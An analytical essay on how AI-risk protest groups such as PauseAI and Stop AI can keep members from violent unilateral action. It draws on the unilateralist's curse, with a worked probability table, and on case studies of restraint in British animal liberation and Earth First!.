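# How AI safety communities can keep alarm from turning into drastic unilateral action

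## The problem: many frightened people, any one of whom can act

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. Some researchers and campaigners think that artificial intelligence poses such a risk because a company could build a system more capable than people and fail to control it, and everyone would die. Since 2023, a small protest movement has demanded that governments pause or ban the most advanced systems. Stop AI (2025), a protest group in San Francisco, headed one press release "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" It announced a peaceful two-hour demonstration outside an office of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

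Nearly everyone who believes that headline marches, writes to legislators, or does nothing much. But on 10 April 2026 somebody attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with an incendiary weapon, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder and arson. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported a few days later that there was no clear trend of AI-related violence. The campaign group PauseAI, on whose public chat server the suspect had posted, condemned the attack. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) also argued that without organised peaceful movements the world would get "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone".

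A community that sincerely believes in the danger has to keep a very small number of its members and people on its fringes from doing something terrible about it. This is hard partly because one person can carry out an attack even if the other 999 of a movement's 1,000 supporters stay peaceful.

Readers new to this field need to know four groups. The AI safety research community has traditionally taken what UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) calls the insider approach, working with AI companies, research centres and think tanks to influence safety procedures and government policy. PauseAI, a volunteer network that Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, says it wants a global halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation. According to *PauseAI has officially disendorsed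 PauseAI US*, the international body cut ties with the American leadership in 2026 over attacks on people's character. Stop AI wants a permanent ban and breaks the law to pursue it. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter launched it in 2024 after leaving PauseAI, where they had pushed for illegal protest; "I kicked them out", Elmore told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Stop AI removed both men in 2025, Kirchner after he allegedly assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence.

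### From petitions to attacks

Drastic unilateral action is a serious, hard-to-reverse act, such as violence or sabotage, that one person or a small cell carries out without the consent of the wider movement. This excludes a woman picketing an office by herself, who can go home without having done any harm, and a general strike, which may be drastic but requires thousands of people to agree to it.

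Activist tactics range from petitions through lawful protest, civil disobedience and property damage to harm to people. Most AI activism is at the mild end. ControlAI, a campaign group that holds no demonstrations, got British parliamentarians to sign a statement on extinction risk, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Lawful protests have grown quickly. About 300 people marched through King's Cross in London in February 2026, which *One year of PauseAI UK* called the largest protest yet devoted to AI risk alone. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covers a nationwide American protest in October. By 21 November, a PauseAI rally had drawn around 1,000 people, according to Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

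Civil disobedience means breaking the law openly, and usually accepting the punishment. Stop AI partly modelled itself on Extinction Rebellion, a British climate movement whose code, *The Rebel Agreement* (2019), asks members not to hide from the legal consequences of their actions. In February 2025, police arrested three Stop AI protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* explains that the group planned to go to trial and plead necessity, the defence that a person broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists had tried the same plea with mixed results. Hunger strikes, which Reichstadter and two others held outside AI companies in September 2025, are hard to place on any such scale because they are lawful and endanger only the striker.

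Most of these people's tactics are mild, which may be surprising given what they believe. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) noted a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates feel and their openness to drastic measures.

### Does breaking things count as violence?

Activists have long argued over whether property damage counts as violence. Those who reserve the word for attacks on people point out that a wrecked machine feels nothing, and that it is useful to have a separate word for hurting someone. Those who define it more broadly reply that fires can spread and hurt people, that owners and guards may use force to protect property, and that much of the public will call saboteurs violent regardless. The broad definition seems safer for a movement to adopt, mainly because of the risk that fires will spread.

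Activist groups' written codes differ on property destruction. Stop the Money Pipeline, an American climate coalition, includes the line "We will not destroy property" in its action pledge. Extinction Rebellion's agreement bars violence "physical or verbal" and the carrying of weapons, but has no line about property.

PauseAI's code of conduct for protesters has no such line either, but it hardly needs one, because anyone who joins a protest promises to obey all applicable laws, and smashing a door is a crime whether or not it counts as violence. PauseAI US goes further. In a November 2025 statement that circulated with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, it said that volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and lawful, that organisers turn away signs with images such as blood, and that one volunteer is assigned to keep the sidewalk clear.

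Stop AI cannot rely on the law in this way because the group intends to break it. In its founding proposal, Stop AI promises that it "will never turn violent", that it will condemn anyone who does, and that its members will do everything possible "short of violence". The group reportedly counts attacks on property as violence, but the proposal never defines the word. This gap matters because a Stop AI member who has already decided to commit crimes has only the meaning of that word to go by, while a PauseAI member can treat anything criminal as off limits.

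### The unilateralist's curse

Even when the rules are clear and nearly everyone accepts them, there is still a reason to expect trouble. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful act to happen too often when any one of many well-meaning people can carry it out alone. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen judge that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and everybody gets the colder climate. In a real case, the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm.

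The reasoning comes from auctions. When many bidders estimate what an oil field is worth, the one with the highest estimate wins and has probably overpaid, which economists call the winner's curse. Similarly, when any one of many altruists can take an action alone, whoever has the highest estimate of its value takes it. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* quotes a description of this person as "the most optimistic outlier."

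In the formal version, *N* people each consider an act whose true value to the common good is *V*. Nobody knows *V*. Each person forms an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's error, and acts if the estimate comes out above zero. When the act is harmful, so that *V* is negative, a person goes wrong if her error is greater than −*V*, which is just enough to make a bad act look good. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability of that is

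*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*).

Each person holds back with probability 1 − *p*. All *N* of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that somebody acts is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Bostrom and colleagues take the case where *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The chance *p* that one person wrongly acts is then the chance that a normal variable lands more than one standard deviation above its mean, about 0.16. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about even, and with twenty it is close to certain. The table shows this case and applies the formula to worse acts and a larger crowd.

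| True value of the act | 1 person | 5 people | 20 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | almost 100% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% | almost 100% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% | 74% |

Almost anyone can see that an act worth −3 is a terrible idea. Any one person has about a 1 in 740 chance of misjudging it, but in a crowd the size of the November rally, there is about a three in four chance that at least one person will.

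The formula shows that a high average level of good sense is weak protection, because one person with much worse judgement than average can act alone. Its figures are not a forecast, since nobody can measure the badness of a firebombing in standard deviations, and people at a rally do not each estimate its value. Nor do they show that a movement should stay small. Frightened people exist whether or not anyone recruits them, and PauseAI defends its own existence by claiming, in effect, that organising them lowers *p* by more than enough to make up for any rise in *N*. The formula does not determine whether that is true.

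Nobody in the model is selfish, and their judgments are unbiased, meaning they are as likely to be too low as too high. Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on voting. Under the theorem's conditions, a group's average judgment gets more accurate as the group grows, but its highest judgment gets less accurate. The problem is most serious for acts that nobody can undo.

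### What a would-be unilateralist should do

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. When several people want to act for the common good and any one of them could do so alone, each should make herself less likely to act, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They offer several ways to do this.

The obvious remedy is for people to discuss their evidence and reasons before anyone acts, so that an outlier may learn what she has missed. Bostrom and colleagues concede that talking is slow, that the parties may not know of each other, and that well-informed people often continue to disagree. Violence poses a worse problem, because someone planning arson has every reason to hide the plan from the group.

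She could instead correct her own estimate in private. Sensible bidders offer less than they think the oil field is worth, because winning would suggest that they had overestimated it. Similarly, a would-be unilateralist should ask what the act is worth on the assumption that she is the most enthusiastic person in the group and everyone else has decided against it, because her choice makes a difference only in that case. If true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1, each person should act only on an estimate above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this calculation, which seems right.

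Deference depends less on how well anyone reasons. A person keeps her opinion but lets someone else's decision govern what she does. Almost any rule that takes the choice away from the outlier will work. In a simulation with five people, letting the tallest one decide did nearly as well as the elaborate calculation. More practical rules are to follow existing laws and customs, to accept the result of a majority vote, or, where no vote is possible, to imagine one and act only if it would pass. American microbiologists followed a rule of this kind in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the next February could agree on guidelines.

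The imaginary vote is the most relevant of these here because a person can hold it alone and in secret. A member of PauseAI or Stop AI who pictured her fellow members voting on a firebombing would know at once that they would reject it. It is less clear who should get a vote. Bostrom and colleagues start with the people able to carry out the act, but they allow that everyone it affects may have a better claim. An activist who says she is acting for all humanity has little reason to object to including more people in the vote.

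### How well the model fits

The curse depends on people acting naively on their own first impression. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* proves that this cannot be a stable pattern among fully rational altruists. Each would reason that her choice matters only if nobody else acts, take the others' inaction as evidence against acting, and hesitate. But if everyone hesitated regardless of their impression, inaction would stop being evidence, so the stable outcome is for each to act with some modest probability. If there are fifteen people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and they want to act only if the odds are better than even, someone with a favourable impression should act about 15% of the time. The group still makes mistakes, and a majority vote gets rid of them much faster. This is sound advice, but it is not much use for describing how a young man in despair behaves.

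Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everyone wants the same thing. Commenters on Hornbein's (2020) well-known critique, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, noticed how much the argument depends on this assumption. Where values differ, someone who acts alone may not be making a mistake about shared goals. Members of AI safety groups probably do share more goals than most people, since those goals drew them in, and the curse explains how good intentions can end in violence. But someone may also attack a building out of rage, or because he wants his life to count for something, and then no argument about estimates will dissuade him.

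The weakest assumption is that people's errors are independent. People in these groups read the same few authors and listen to the same podcasts, so their errors are correlated. If twenty people shared exactly the same error, they would act as one judge, and the chance of a wrong act in the −1 example would drop from 97% to 16%. But in those 16% of cases all twenty would agree, so a vote would not stop them. One of Hornbein's commenters sensibly concluded from this that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally".

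A shared error can also push everyone's estimates in the same direction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. In the model's terms, her claim is that such talk raises everyone's estimate of a desperate act's value. If it raised all estimates by one unit, an act worth −1 would look good to half the people considering it, and the chance that at least one of five went ahead would rise from 58% to 97%. Whether warnings about extinction have that effect is an empirical question that the model can't answer. A warning can be accurate about the danger without raising anyone's estimate of what arson would achieve.

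The lone dissenter may also be right. Hornbein lists people who did great good against the prevailing view, among them Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who wanted his fellow doctors to wash their hands. He argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that a general principle of conformity would add to it. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same worry using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers with access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones, that a vote including outsiders might have favored the leak, and that the unilateralist's curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much obedience.

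None of this does much to justify firebombing. Ellsberg published documents and Semmelweis published an argument, both of which other people could then examine. Nobody gets to review a killing beforehand or reverse it afterward. Hornbein demands that opponents of an act argue from its specific harms rather than from vague heuristics, which is easy to do for arson and murder.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks societies have mostly learned to contain the problem through treaties, regulators, and procedures such as drug trials that catch a bad idea before it does harm. He expects the curse to matter most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI fits all three categories. Activists could cite him to support their complaint that any one AI company can risk everybody's life, but the complaint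 applies equally to an activist who takes such a risk alone to stop the companies.

Societies have long regulated violence, unlike AI, and the threat of prison restrains most people. It works less well on someone who expects no future in which to serve the sentence. Stop AI's proposal, in a passage that defends barricades but goes on to reject violence, says that criminal records do not matter if everyone is dead. For a person who believes this, much of the restraint has to come from elsewhere, often from internal brakes, meaning anything members of a group do to stop other members from adopting more violent tactics.

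## How members restrain each other: the British animal liberation movement

Few militant groups commit as much violence as they could. Police and prisons account for some of this restraint, but members also argue with each other, set rules, call off attacks and denounce people who go too far. *The internal brakes on violent escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2018) catalogues such behaviour in three very different British milieus: jihadists between 2005 and 2016, the extreme right in the 1990s, and the animal liberation movement from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s.

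They chose such different cases so that their categories would not depend on one ideology or one level of violence. They read memoirs, movement magazines, court records and earlier scholarship, and added a handful of interviews. They marked the moments when members warned against escalation, tried to stop it as it happened, or criticised or punished someone for it afterwards. Then they sorted these moments into categories, which they redrafted fifteen times.

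Escalation here means a move to tactics more violent than those the group normally uses and regards as acceptable. By this definition, street fighters who refuse to kill are restraining escalation, and so were al-Qaeda's leaders when they tried to stop their allies from attacking places of worship. The researchers tracked tactics rather than opinions because a person's views can become much more extreme while her behaviour stays the same.

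The method describes brakes but does not measure how well they work. An activist who condemns a bombing may mean it or may want to avoid police attention, and people who write memoirs tend to make their past selves look better than they were. Frequent braking can even be a bad sign, since members may be arguing against violence because somebody has just proposed it. For this reason, Busher and colleagues warn readers not to use their typology as a checklist.

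### The Animal Liberation Front

The longer version of the study, *The Internal Brakes on Violent Escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2019), includes a history of the animal liberation movement, the part of the animal rights movement that is willing to break the law. The liberation movement grew out of hunt sabotage, in which activists disrupt fox hunts. In 1972 Ronnie Lee, Cliff Goodman and four others formed the Band of Mercy, partly because they thought the hunt saboteurs' commitment to nonviolence made them easy targets for angry hunt supporters. They began by damaging hunt vehicles and had moved on to arson within about a year. In 1976, after time in prison, Lee founded the Animal Liberation Front with about thirty other activists. The Front did about £250,000 of damage in its first year.

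The Animal Liberation Front had almost no structure. Any vegetarians or vegans who followed its guidelines could carry out an action and call themselves members. This is leaderless resistance, in which separate cells or individuals share a cause and a name but take no orders, and the Earth Liberation Front later copied it. The main guideline, set out in the Animal Liberation Front's credo, is that activists must take "all precautions not to harm any animal (human or otherwise)", but nobody could order a cell to obey it.

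Many activists did not show this restraint. In the 1980s and 1990s, some used other names, chiefly the Animal Rights Militia and the Justice Department, to send letter bombs and attack scientists' homes and cars. The movement killed nobody in this period, though Busher and colleagues acknowledge that this was partly luck. Three activists died during protests over the same period.

The researchers say that one could read this history as a series of failures of restraint or as forty years of remarkably effective restraint. Both readings seem right. The credo did not stop people from terrorising laboratory staff, but something kept nearly all of them from trying to kill.

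### Five kinds of reason to hold back

Busher and colleagues sort brakes by the reasoning behind them. Strategic brakes rest on the belief that violence will not work. Activists often told each other that a risk was not "worth it", since they could help no animals from prison. Lee sometimes argued that he had no moral objection to hurting people and opposed it because it would lose the movement public support. Strategic brakes offer little protection, because someone who holds back only for tactical reasons may stop holding back if those reasons no longer seem to apply.

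Strategic brakes can work even on very angry people. When a young hunt saboteur, Mike Hill, died in 1991, a vigil outside the home of the driver involved turned into a raid on the house, and police arrested several people. Two years later, 15-year-old Tom Worby died under a huntsman's vehicle. Many saboteurs wanted revenge, but local saboteurs, who would have had to live with the consequences, asked for calm, and nobody retaliated.

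Moral restraint relies on the belief that violence is wrong. In 1984 the pacifist Peace News collective stopped letting the Front's supporters' group use its postal box, arguing that "humans are animals too, even vivisectors are animals". But moral reasoning can also favour killing. Jerry Vlasak, an American press officer for the Front, suggested that assassinating five to fifteen vivisectors might save millions of animals, though no killings followed.

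Other brakes depend on self-image, which the researchers call ego maintenance. People refuse to do something because they don't see it as something their group does. The activist Keith Mann wrote in his memoir, "I object so greatly to the use of violence that I joined the ALF". He counted only attacks on individuals as violence, so he could damage property with a clear conscience. A group can also protect its image by letting people act under another name, as Lee proposed in 1981. Busher and colleagues think self-image reduced violence rather than just moving it to another name, because attacks on people stayed rare for the next thirty years. That is reasonable, although fear of prison could partly explain why the attacks were rare.

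How activists see their opponents also affects how willing they are to hurt them. Mann described a hunt near Manchester where years of fighting had settled into a kind of truce. He could follow it alone without fear of attack, some of the hunters bought him drinks, and one told him the dates of meets over the phone. It is harder to hurt people after getting to know them this way. Elsewhere in the movement, activists compared animal researchers to Nazi doctors.

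Organisational brakes on violence depend on what a group has equipped itself to do. Animal liberationists never stockpiled weapons, even when new laws left them fewer ways to protest. To begin a campaign of killing, they would have needed new skills and equipment as well as a change of mind.

### From the magazine to the aftermath

Members can restrain each other long before an attack or only after it. *How the “Internal Brakes” on Violent Escalation Work and Fail* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2021) distinguishes four settings for this restraint by their distance from the attack.

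The most distant is movement building, where people argue about principles with no particular action in view. Some of the more radical animal liberationists founded the magazine *Arkangel* in 1989 to bring the movement together. Moderates used it to criticise the radical flank, the part of a movement that uses more confrontational tactics than the rest. Robin Webb, a press officer for the Front, argued there in 1990 that arson endangers life because nobody can clear a department store of mice and spiders. His argument appealed to his readers' existing belief that animals' lives matter, though it might seem strange to an outsider. The researchers concede that the magazine's effect is hard to determine.

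Activists planning an action have to weigh general principles against practical details. When Mann and his colleagues were planning a campaign against the chemist chain Boots, they chose to enter its kennels instead of its laboratory because they were less likely to run into guards there. Mann also claimed that activists had called off many arson attacks because they feared the fire would spread.

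During an action, people respond to what they see around them. The researchers give an example from outside their three cases. In 1984 Kerry Noble, a leading member of an American far-right group, was about to bomb a church in Kansas City because its congregation was gay. He hesitated, looked at the people around him, saw that they were much like himself, and gave up the plan.

Busher and colleagues found a surprising amount of braking right after escalation, when earlier brakes had already failed. In 1989 a bomb went off at Bristol University. In June 1990 car bombs targeted a vet at a government defence laboratory and a Bristol scientist, and the second injured a baby in a pushchair. The Front condemned the 1989 attack, *Arkangel* printed letters expressing shock and disgust, and even Lee suggested that such attacks went too far. Activists did not use explosives of that type again, which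 Busher and colleagues take as a sign that condemning an attack afterwards can affect what happens next.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Nobody claimed responsibility for the two car bombs, so it is hard to know whether the bombers cared what *Arkangel*'s readers thought. Three years later, a group called the Justice Department began a wave of attacks, claiming 31 in 1993 and about 100 in 1994, many of them by post. The group said it wanted to injure people, which was unusual in this movement. Condemnation may have discredited car bombs but not the broader idea of injuring people.

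Members' efforts to restrain each other also had to reach the activists drawn to extreme tactics. Barry Horne and Gurjeet Aujla, who carried out separate bombing campaigns in the 1990s, worked largely alone. According to Busher and colleagues, activists who turned to more extreme tactics had usually drifted into cliques with little connection to the wider movement. Debates in the movement's magazines could do little to restrain activists who no longer read them.

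### How a brake works

Rules are the most visible mechanism, but the record contains much less evidence of enforcement. The clearest case of enforcement began in 1995, when activists firebombed the White Hart, a pub in Sussex, because two exporters of live animals drank there. The landlord's family was in the flat upstairs. The Front's supporters' group normally gave money to activists facing trial, which a journalist who studied the movement thought encouraged young members to take risks. This time, after a long argument, the group narrowly voted to withhold the money but still offer moral support.

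No similar attack followed, but one case can't show that the vote was the reason, especially since police had arrested the attackers. The sanction was still sensible, because it removed a subsidy for dangerous crimes without cutting the defendants off from everyone they knew. It is less encouraging that the vote was close even though a family could have burned to death.

Moderates also restrained fellow activists by telling them that the public was broadly sympathetic and that only a mass movement could win. Activists who accepted this had less reason to think of themselves as guerrillas.

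Members can also change what their group is able to do. From 1980, regional Animal Liberation Leagues organised daytime invasions of laboratories, some with as many as 300 people, to collect evidence while doing little damage. Some activists trained to stay nonviolent during actions, even when provoked. A 1984 raid on a Royal College of Surgeons site led to a successful prosecution over badly ventilated cages, and successes like this inspired imitators around the country.

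Then police began making mass arrests and courts passed heavy sentences. The Leagues closed down in 1984, and activists went back to secret raids. The authorities were entitled to prosecute people for breaking into laboratories, but activists who showed their faces in daylight were easier to catch than those who came at night, so punishment fell most heavily on those using the less destructive tactic.

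The last mechanism lets members step back without losing face. Even in violent groups, most people find violence frightening or repugnant, and some go along with it because they don't want to look like cowards. If a group treats restraint as a sign of discipline or dignity, a member can back out and keep her friends' respect. After Tom Worby's death, Mann wondered whether declining to take revenge made the saboteurs more mature than the IRA, although he also worried that it made them more vulnerable. Busher and colleagues admit that evidence for this mechanism is scarce, since few activists will say they were looking for an excuse to back out.

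### Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty

Some of the best evidence on saving face comes from a later campaign, Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, which ran from 1999 to 2014 and tried to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, then the world's largest contract animal-testing company. *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020) draws on interviews with twenty of the campaign's organisers, most of whom had been to prison. The campaign showed restraint only by this movement's standards. An open organisation researched and publicised targets. Some activists then demonstrated, while others, mostly underground, burned cars, broke windows and threatened to harm people's children.

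The campaign against Huntingdon was at first less violent than the letter bombs of the early 1990s. Activists camped outside directors' homes and pressured Huntingdon's investors and suppliers, more than 250 of which eventually cut their ties. These successes made worse violence seem unnecessary. One activist recalled a protest by about ten people at which somebody kicked over a table of champagne. The next day he read accounts from terrified witnesses in the *Financial Times*, and the company they had protested against had dropped Huntingdon.

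In 2001 Huntingdon reportedly came within hours of bankruptcy before the Bank of England stepped in. That February, attackers had beaten its managing director outside his home and assaulted its marketing director. Such assaults remained rare. The campaign's spokeswoman condemned both attacks, but some prominent figures in the movement, including Lee, did not.

A case from 2004 is more informative because the tactic worked. Activists outside the campaign stole the body of a woman whose son-in-law co-owned a guinea pig farm, and refused to return it until the farm stopped breeding the animals. The owners eventually gave in, but nobody repeated the tactic. One veteran called it a "master stroke" in the short term and a public relations disaster in the long term. Fear of prison may also have deterred people, although it had not deterred them from arson.

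Repression had mixed effects. One organiser said that the more the authorities clamped down on open protest, the more serious the underground attacks became. In May 2007, 700 police officers raided 32 addresses in Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium, and courts later sentenced seven of the campaign's leaders to between four and eleven years in prison. Some of the remaining activists wanted to go completely underground.

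In Britain, most activists turned instead to winning over the public and promoting veganism. One former organiser put this down largely to "massive blatant fear". Ellefsen and Busher agree that fear mattered, but they point out that frightened activists could also have become more secretive and more violent. Talk of public support gave them a respectable reason to become milder. Even so, prison was probably the main reason for the change. The study also offers little evidence about the underground cells, since most interviewees came from the open side of the campaign.

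### When someone declares the condition met

Busher and colleagues often found conditional restraint, which rules out violence only until some stated condition is met. Leaders say that violence is acceptable in self-defence or as a last resort, then insist that things have not reached that point. This helps them keep militants in the group without approving anything the militants want to do, and it keeps opponents nervous.

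If people are told only that the time is wrong for violence, someone may declare that the time has come, and the argument will no longer restrain those who agree. Al-Muhajiroun, a British Islamist group, had long avoided direct association with terrorism, partly because illegal activity would have made it harder to preach. When Islamic State proclaimed a caliphate in 2014, Al-Muhajiroun activists argued that a religious authority now existed that could sanction a campaign of violence, and the group publicly embraced Islamic State.

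Activists also don't always carry out a conditional threat when its condition is met. In 1997 the Animal Rights Militia threatened to kill five vivisectors if Barry Horne, then on hunger strike in prison, died. He survived that strike but died during another in 2001, and nobody carried out the threat, which may always have been a bluff.

"Last resort" seems an especially bad condition for a leaderless movement, because any member can decide for herself that everything else has failed. Requiring approval from a body that one person cannot impersonate is safer, and resembles the votes that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. But even this can fail if a new body claims the authority, as Al-Muhajiroun's example shows.

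### When expulsion backfires

Expelling violent members seems to be the strongest restraint available. The far-right British National Party had set up a group called Combat 18 to defend it against anti-fascists. In 1993 the party won a council seat in east London, and members who wanted to win elections gained influence. The party phased out its street activity and banned Combat 18.

The party itself became less violent as it lost some of its street fighters and attracted people less inclined to brawl. But Combat 18 became more violent, since moderates had lost what influence they had over it. Busher and colleagues describe the ban as a brake that backfired, or at least moved the violence elsewhere. Much of Combat 18's violence was internal, and in 1997 its leader killed a friend of his main rival. A former member later said that this death had probably saved lives by ending the group's plans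 for a race war.

An organisation may have to expel someone to protect its members and its name, but it then has less chance of noticing what they do next or talking them out of it. The British animal liberation movement may have had this problem. In May 1984 the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection expelled the Front's supporters' group from its London offices, reportedly over the targeting of individuals. The Animal Rights Militia bombed scientists' homes and cars in the winter of 1985–86. Nothing shows that the expulsion caused the bombings, and the Union could hardly have kept hosting the group. Stop AI faced the same difficulty when it removed its co-founder in 2025.

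### Studies since 2021

Other researchers have applied the typology to Northern Ireland. Dowling's *Pulling the Brakes on Political Violence* (2024) uses it to explain why the Provisional IRA limited its violence before and after the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, and partly credits spaces for nonviolent activism within the wider movement. An earlier study, *Reality Check*, covers the republican group that bombed Omagh in August 1998. It attributes the change in the group's violence over the next nine years largely to new laws and security measures, and partly to internal brakes.

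These studies suggest that the categories are useful outside the cases that produced them, but they are a weak test. Busher and Bjørgo observe in *Restraint in Terrorist Groups and Radical Milieus* (2020) that almost any group, examined closely, shows some kind of restraint. Finding brakes in a group that held back therefore does not show that the brakes were the reason. A better test would compare groups under similar pressure, some with a particular brake and some without it, and count how many in each set escalated.

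## Earth First! and the Earth Liberation Front

American radical environmentalism comes a little closer to such a comparison, because people who shared a cause and much of their history adopted different rules in the early 1990s. Dave Foreman, Mike Roselle and three others founded Earth First! in 1980. In her history *Earth First!: Environmental Apocalypse*, Martha Lee counts over sixty people at the first national gathering. Members believed that ecological collapse was already under way and that mainstream environmental groups were bargaining away the last wild places. Their slogan was "No Compromise in Defense of Mother Earth!"

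Earth First! activists did much of their work in public, such as blockading logging roads and sitting in trees. But many of them also approved of monkeywrenching, their word for sabotaging the machinery of logging and development, and Foreman published a manual on it called *Ecodefense*. The manual recommended tree spiking, which means driving metal spikes into trees so that sawing them becomes dangerous and expensive. Foreman expected timber companies to give up on spiked forests. In 1986 the Los Angeles Times article *Environmental 'Warriors' Use Radical Tactics to Make Point* quoted him calling such sabotage "nonviolent". The supervisor of an Oregon forest where trees had been spiked twice told the paper that these were "very violent acts".

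### George Alexander and the renunciation of spiking

On 8 May 1987 a saw hit a spike in a log at a Louisiana-Pacific mill in Cloverdale, California, and shattered. A section of the blade struck George Alexander, a 23-year-old worker, in the face and throat. It broke his jaw in five places and cut his jugular vein, and a friend held his veins together for an hour until the ambulance came. Alexander described all this to the Earth First! organiser Judi Bari, who published his account in *The Secret History of Tree Spiking* (1993). He also told her that the blade was already cracked and that his foreman had dismissed complaints about it.

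Newspapers blamed Earth First!, but nobody established who had spiked the log. The sheriff investigated a local landowner who admitted spiking trees on his own property, then dropped the case without charges. Bari thought somebody might have spiked the log after loggers cut it down, and that Earth First! almost certainly had nothing to do with it. Foreman called the injury unfortunate but said he was more concerned about forests, owls and salmon. Bari said that anyone who advocates a tactic "had better be prepared to take responsibility for its results". This seems right, because Foreman could not choose who read his manual or check whether they followed its safety advice.

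Bari had been a union activist before she joined Earth First! in 1988, and also belonged to the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), a radical union. In March 1990 Gene Lawhorn, an Oregon mill worker, publicly challenged her to renounce tree spiking, and she did on the spot. On 11 April she, Roselle, the songwriter Darryl Cherney and others issued a statement outside a Louisiana-Pacific mill. They argued that loggers and mill workers were neighbours who should be allies, and that timber companies would happily run a spiked log through a mill for the publicity. They also admitted that they could not speak for all of Earth First!, because each group set its own policy.

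That Green Union Guy (2015), a pseudonymous IWW member who sides with Bari, maintains in *The Secret History of Tree Spiking, Part 3* that no Earth First! group in the area had ever spiked a tree. If so, the local groups gave up a tactic they weren't using. They gained credibility with workers, who had good reason to want a public promise.

Bari later made a practical case against spiking as well. In the second part of *The Secret History of Tree Spiking*, she reviewed ten years of spiking and found scores of cases. In most of them, officials or companies had removed the spikes and cut the trees anyway. Foreman's economic argument worked badly on public land, where the Forest Service bore the cost. By her figures, the Service was already losing about $400 million a year on timber sales and had not stopped selling. Spiking also put other activists in danger. In June 1987, an Oregon logger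 whose chainsaw had hit a spike began cutting down a tree with a protester eighty feet up in it.

Bari's best example is Trout Creek in California. Activists were negotiating a compromise with the owner, a utility company, until spikes turned up and the company angrily broke off the talks. An Earth First! member then organised customers to withhold one dollar each from their bills, and the company agreed to spare the whole grove. Bari was arguing a case, and she could not count timber sales that officials had decided against for fear of spikes without saying so. But even a sympathetic historian of Earth First! could name only two sales that spiking had cancelled, and loggers had since cut the trees in one of them.

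### Redwood Summer

Bari wanted a mass movement instead of small bands of saboteurs. She had helped start an IWW local that included timber workers. In Ongerth's *You Brought it On Yourself, Judi*, she describes an unwritten code of treating loggers as potential allies: "We are not going to be yelling at the loggers". She and others planned Redwood Summer, a 1990 campaign of civil disobedience modelled on the 1964 drive to register Black voters in Mississippi. Its nonviolence code prohibited all property destruction, including damage to logging equipment, and banned alcohol at the base camp.

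On 24 May, before the first major action, a bomb exploded in Bari's car as she and Cherney drove through Oakland. It left her permanently injured and unable to take part that summer. The police and the FBI treated both as suspects and told reporters that tape and nails from the car could have been used to make the bomb. Prosecutors twice postponed charging them, and in July declined to file charges for lack of evidence. The bomber's identity was still unknown 25 years later.

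The campaign's organisers now had an obvious reason for revenge, and some volunteers did not want to put up with the code. The organisers kept it and went ahead with the campaign. In *Redwood Summer*, a participant's account from that winter, Kelpie Wilson estimates that 5,000 people took part, most for a weekend or two, and that police arrested about 250. Organisers trained thousands of people in nonviolence. At Fort Bragg in July, two lines of police stood between the protesters and a crowd of angry loggers, and the organisers invited the loggers to send speakers to their stage. The first few speakers were hostile. Then a man told the crowd that he had left the mill, and was now on welfare, because he could no longer help destroy the land he grew up in.

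All this saved one small grove that summer, and Wilson and several others thought about calling a press conference to declare the campaign a failure. The protests achieved more over the longer term. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Second Decade (1990-2000)*, a 1996 protest over the Headwaters redwoods drew about 8,000 people, and police arrested around 1,000 of them. Years of such protests contributed to a deal in which the timber company agreed to sell its most valuable groves to the state.

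### The split

Foreman and his closest associates left Earth First! around the time of Redwood Summer, only partly because of tree spiking. They were facing trial in a sabotage case and felt the movement had not supported them. They also thought it was losing sight of wilderness as it took up labour and other social causes. In the movement's journal, Paul Watson, a co-founder of the marine campaign group Sea Shepherd, attacked Bari's alliance with workers. He wrote that loggers had decided to let companies exploit them, but "The trees have not."

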